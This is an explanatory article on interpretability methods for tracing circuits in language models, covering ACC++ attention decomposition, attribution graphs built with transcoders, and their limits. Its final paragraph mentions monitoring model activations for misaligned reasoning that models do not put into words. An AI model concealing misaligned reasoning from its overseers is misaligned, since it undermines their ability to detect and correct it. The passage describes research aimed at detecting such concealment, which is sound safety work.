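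Recomputing the weight matters because a token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a score of 3 and "John" a score of 1, which puts 88% of its attention on "Mary". If one component added 2 to Mary's score alone, removing it makes the scores equal and lowers Mary's weight to 50%. If another component added 1 to both scores, removing it leaves the weight at 88%. Looking only at Mary's score would lead someone to count both components as causes of the attention to "Mary".

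On the indirect-object task, ACC++ keeps an average of 154 edges per prompt in GPT-2 small and 215 in Gemma 2 2B. An earlier version, which used a linear proxy for the competition between tokens, kept 639 and 7,086, respectively.

The signals help explain why circuits differ between sentence templates. The order of the names matters most in GPT-2 small, while the wording matters more in Pythia-160M. When the answer is the second name, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labeller described as the second item in a pair. A name mover then attends to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, the same name mover responds to different signals about sentence structure. A map with only heads as nodes could hide this difference. The labels are less certain than the edges, because another language model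 wrote and judged them. The label fitted a signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

An ACC++ edge comes close to a tested intervention because the method calculates exactly how removing the selected signals would change one attention weight, with everything else held fixed. This calculation does not show whether the model's answer would change, so Franco and colleagues also ablated some of the signals in the running model, and these ablations often had a measurable effect on its performance. The method does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so every path stops when it reaches an MLP.

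*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) points out another advantage of using a single pass, which is that it removes nothing from the model, so self-repair cannot hide a head's importance. But a single pass also cannot show that backup heads exist.

### Attribution graphs in a replacement model

Anthropic's interpretability team introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace paths through MLPs as well. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, whose features are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, it holds the attention weights at their recorded values and adds a fixed error term wherever the transcoders fail to match the original MLPs, so the replacement model gives the same output as the original.

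With attention fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear, so the edge between them is

edge = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

where the weight combines all the routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Suppose a feature with activation 3 has a connection of weight 0.5 to a later feature. The edge is 1.5. If other features add 0.8 and the error term adds 0.7, the later feature's input is 3.0. Switching off the first feature lowers this input by exactly 1.5, but almost a quarter of the input comes from the error term and has no explanation.

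The edge is exact only within the replacement model. In the original model, changing the earlier feature may also change later heads' attention patterns and how much the transcoders' outputs differ from those of the real MLPs. The researchers therefore check important paths by changing features in the original model. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path through features for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Such a check confirms that a group of features has the predicted effect, but it covers only a few of a graph's many edges.

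Holding attention fixed also hides any feature that works by redirecting a head, as the S-inhibition heads do. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a small project on GPT-2, trains additional transcoders for queries and keys so that the attention weights also come from features. This exposes the missing influences, but each replacement is another source of error.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata questions whether researchers need a replacement model, arguing that most neurons are understandable as they are, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier evidence of hopelessly mixed neurons was misread. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds, researchers could calculate edges between the model's own neurons without reconstruction error. They would still need to test those edges, because a gradient through real neurons can fail in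 the same way as in the ReLU example.

Anthropic's interpretability team has become less focused on complete maps. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had historically aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One goal is to monitor models' activations for misaligned reasoning that they do not put into words, which does not require a map of edges. But Lindsey also wants to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which requires knowing what would have happened if some part of the model had been different.
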